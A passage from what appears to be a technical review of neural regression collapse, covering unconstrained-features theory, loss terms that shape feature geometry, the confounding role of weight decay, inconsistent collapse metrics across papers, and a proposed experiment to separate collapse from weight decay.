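where $F$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues keep the thresholds fixed. They prove that, with a penalty on the features, all training examples of a grade share the same features, that these points lie on one line along the final weight vector, and that they follow the order of the grades. If the penalty is too strong, the only solution has all features at zero, as in ordinary regression.

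As the penalty goes to zero, the thresholds determine where the middle grades lie. If $F$ is the logistic function and the thresholds are −1 and 1, the best score for the middle of three grades is 0, halfway between them, but this gives the grade a probability of only 46%. With thresholds at −3 and 3, the probability rises to 91%. The thresholds limit how well the network can fit the middle grade, whatever the inputs are.

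Like other results from the UFM, this theory does not cover new data. But ordinal tasks could help settle the dispute. A network can assign every training example to the right grade, so researchers can compare networks from the point where they reach zero training error, and the features still have to preserve the order of the grades.

### Training the features to match the targets

Zhang and colleagues changed the geometry of the features through the loss function, so their experiments are the closest to a direct test. In their artificial tasks, a network trained on only 100 examples had to recover the coordinates of points on a shape from 100 input variables, 96 of which were pure noise. The table gives the test MSE, averaged over ten runs.

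| Extra term in the loss | Swiss roll | Torus | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.99 | 3.01 | 0.154 |
| Lower the dimension, ignoring the targets | 2.74 | 1.13 | 0.171 |
| Match the targets' dimension | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.090 |
| Match the distances between targets | 1.83 | 0.95 | 0.036 |
| Match both | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.013 |

Matching the dimension worked much better than simply lowering it. On the Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet, the term that ignored the targets squeezed the features almost onto a line, and the network trained with it had more than four times the error of the one trained to match the dimension. This supports the warning about over-compression. But the over-compressed network still did no worse than the one with no extra term, as on the Cheetah-run task.

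The benefits were smaller on photographs. Over three runs, the average error in estimating age fell from 7.80 years to 7.32 with both terms, and to 7.64 with the dimension term alone.

The artificial tasks have few examples and many noisy inputs. Dong and colleagues also found that features with a dimension near the targets' work best in such conditions, and they suggest that the same training could do harm when data are ample and clean. Zhang and colleagues' results cannot settle whether it does, and they did not measure neural regression collapse. The dimension term also uses information about the targets, which the plain lowering term does not, so the two differ in more than the final dimension.

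### Weight decay creates collapse and shrinks predictions

The main difficulty is that most of the evidence comes from varying weight decay, which changes the features and the size of the predictions together. Halving all of a classifier's scores changes none of its decisions, because the highest score is still the highest. But in regression, a network that predicts only half of each target's deviation from the mean leaves 25% of the variance unexplained. Strong weight decay could therefore look harmful in regression and harmless in classification even if collapse itself had no effect in either.

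In the UFM example with two targets, the training error rises with $c$ while NRC1 stays at zero, so NRC1 cannot explain the increase.

Freezing the features and refitting the final layer to the training data without a penalty could separate error due to shrinkage from error due to lost information. In the example, at $c=0.01$, refitting reduces the training error from 0.02 to zero, because the features still determine both targets. At $c=0.09$, refitting reduces the error from 0.13 to 0.04, and the remaining 0.04 is the variance of the target that the features no longer determine.

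Rangamani and Unal's fourth measurement is already a refit of this kind. In their collapsed layers, the refitted error was comparable to the network's own, which suggests that a shrunken final layer was not the main source of the remaining training error there. Repeating the refit on Dong and colleagues' Halfcheetah networks and measuring the error on new data would show how much of the rise in test error a refit can undo.

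### Regression has no common starting point

In classification, researchers can compare networks that differ in collapse but all have zero training error, and so fit the training data equally well by that measure. Regression has no equivalent basis for comparison, because two networks whose $R^2$ has plateaued can still have very different errors.

Driving the training error to zero would not help when the targets contain noise, because the network would have to memorise the noise. Weight decay also keeps the training error above zero. As a result, the collapsed networks in regression comparisons usually also fit the training data worse than the uncollapsed ones.

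### Different measurements and training

The two groups also studied networks trained in very different ways.

| | Rangamani and Unal | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks | 8 to 10 layers | 1 to 5 hidden layers, usually 3 |
| Where they measured collapse | Every layer | Mainly the last-layer features |
| Meaning of intrinsic dimension | Linear rank | Coordinates on a possibly curved surface |
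| Training on small robot datasets | 1,000 epochs | 5 million epochs |
| Main evidence on new data | Gap between training and test loss | Test MSE, and return on one task |

Even NRC1 has a different formula in each paper. Rangamani and Unal divide the total variance outside the main subspace by the total variance, so examples with long feature vectors count most. Dong and colleagues first rescale every centred feature vector to length 1. Suppose one example's centred feature vector has a component of length 10 in the subspace and 0.1 outside it, and another's has 0.1 in each. Rangamani and Unal's formula gives 0.0002 for the pair, which looks like complete collapse. Dong and colleagues' formula gives 0.25, about the value of their uncollapsed Halfcheetah network.

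Dong and colleagues found that adding layers increases collapse, so a result from a network with three hidden layers may not hold for one with eight. In their collapsed networks, the dimension of the features also fell from layer to layer, and the predictions could have a much lower dimension than the last-layer features.

### What the discarded directions contain

Whether collapse helps probably depends on what it removes. The four timings in SGEMM differ mainly because of measurement noise. Suppose the part they share has variance 1 and each timing has independent noise with variance 0.01. The covariance matrix then has one eigenvalue of 4.01 and three of 0.01. A penalty between these values removes the three directions in which the timings differ. Those differences are unpredictable for a new setting, so removing them loses no useful information and gives the network less opportunity to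 overfit.

In CARLA 2D, the small eigenvalue corresponds to steering. It is small because steering angles have a narrow numerical range, not because they are unpredictable. A penalty between 0.024 and 209 removes this direction in the same way, but losing the steering signal is much worse for a driver.

In the unconstrained features model (UFM), the solution depends on how much the targets vary in each direction, not on whether the inputs can predict that variation. Low-rank targets favour collapse because the discarded directions are empty or noisy. Full-rank targets, such as the torques of a robot's joints, may need every direction. Neither kind of dataset can support a general claim about regression.

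### The missing theorem

None of these papers proves a bound on test error in terms of the three regression collapse conditions, and Dong and colleagues list such a bound as future work. Rangamani and Unal refer to the generalisation bounds for low-rank networks, but those bounds are far too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem comes closest. If the features of inputs with the same target have a Gaussian distribution, with variance $k$ in each of $d$ directions, its bound on the gap between training and test error becomes

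$$2L\sqrt{dk},$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the final predictor can change. The square root is the typical distance of a feature vector from the mean for its target. If inputs with the same target have nearly the same features, a predictor that is not too steep must treat them alike.

But the bound depends on how the features vary over the whole distribution of inputs, not just the training set. A network that has memorised shuffled targets can have collapsed training features while the features of new inputs with the same target are widely scattered. The theorem therefore requires something like test collapse, which low NRC1 on the training examples does not guarantee.

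### An experiment that could separate the causes

To isolate collapse, one would vary it with weight decay held fixed and compare networks at the same training error. One way is to add a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss}+\frac{\mu}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M\frac{\lVert (I-P_W)h_i\rVert^2}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the centred feature vector of training example $i$, $M$ is the number of examples and $P_W$ projects onto the span of the final weight vectors. A positive $\mu$ encourages collapse and a negative one discourages it. With the final layer fixed, a network can change this term without changing its predictions, by adjusting only the part of the features that the final layer ignores. It can also lower the term by enlarging the rest of the features, which does change the predictions, so the comparison at equal training error is essential. A separate set of runs should change the features'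 dimension inside this span, with a term like Zhang and colleagues', because over-compression happens there.

With artificial data, researchers could give ten targets a true rank of 2, 5 or 10, with noise equal to 0%, 10% or 30% of their variance. Testing five levels of collapse with ten random seeds for each combination would require 450 networks for each of the two terms. Ten seeds per setting would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 standard deviations between two settings.

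Researchers should save a copy of the network each time its training error falls to one of several fixed values. They could then compare networks that fit the training data equally well, both before and after the networks begin to fit the noise. Some networks may need more steps than others to reach the same error, so researchers would also have to record training length and check whether it explains any differences in test error. They should report test error separately for each direction of the targets, because a combined figure could hide the loss of a direction along which the targets vary little.

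If collapse itself does harm, test error should rise with collapse even when training error and weight decay are held fixed. If weight decay was responsible instead, test error should stay flat as collapse increases. If the effect of collapse depends on the targets, collapse should help with rank-2 targets and noisy data but hurt with rank-10 targets and clean data. Further runs with shuffled targets would show which measures of collapse look equally good when there is nothing to learn.

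Dong and colleagues' robot networks each took about 20 hours to train on a high-end graphics chip. At that rate, 450 networks would take 9,000 hours, so it is more practical to start with small artificial tasks.
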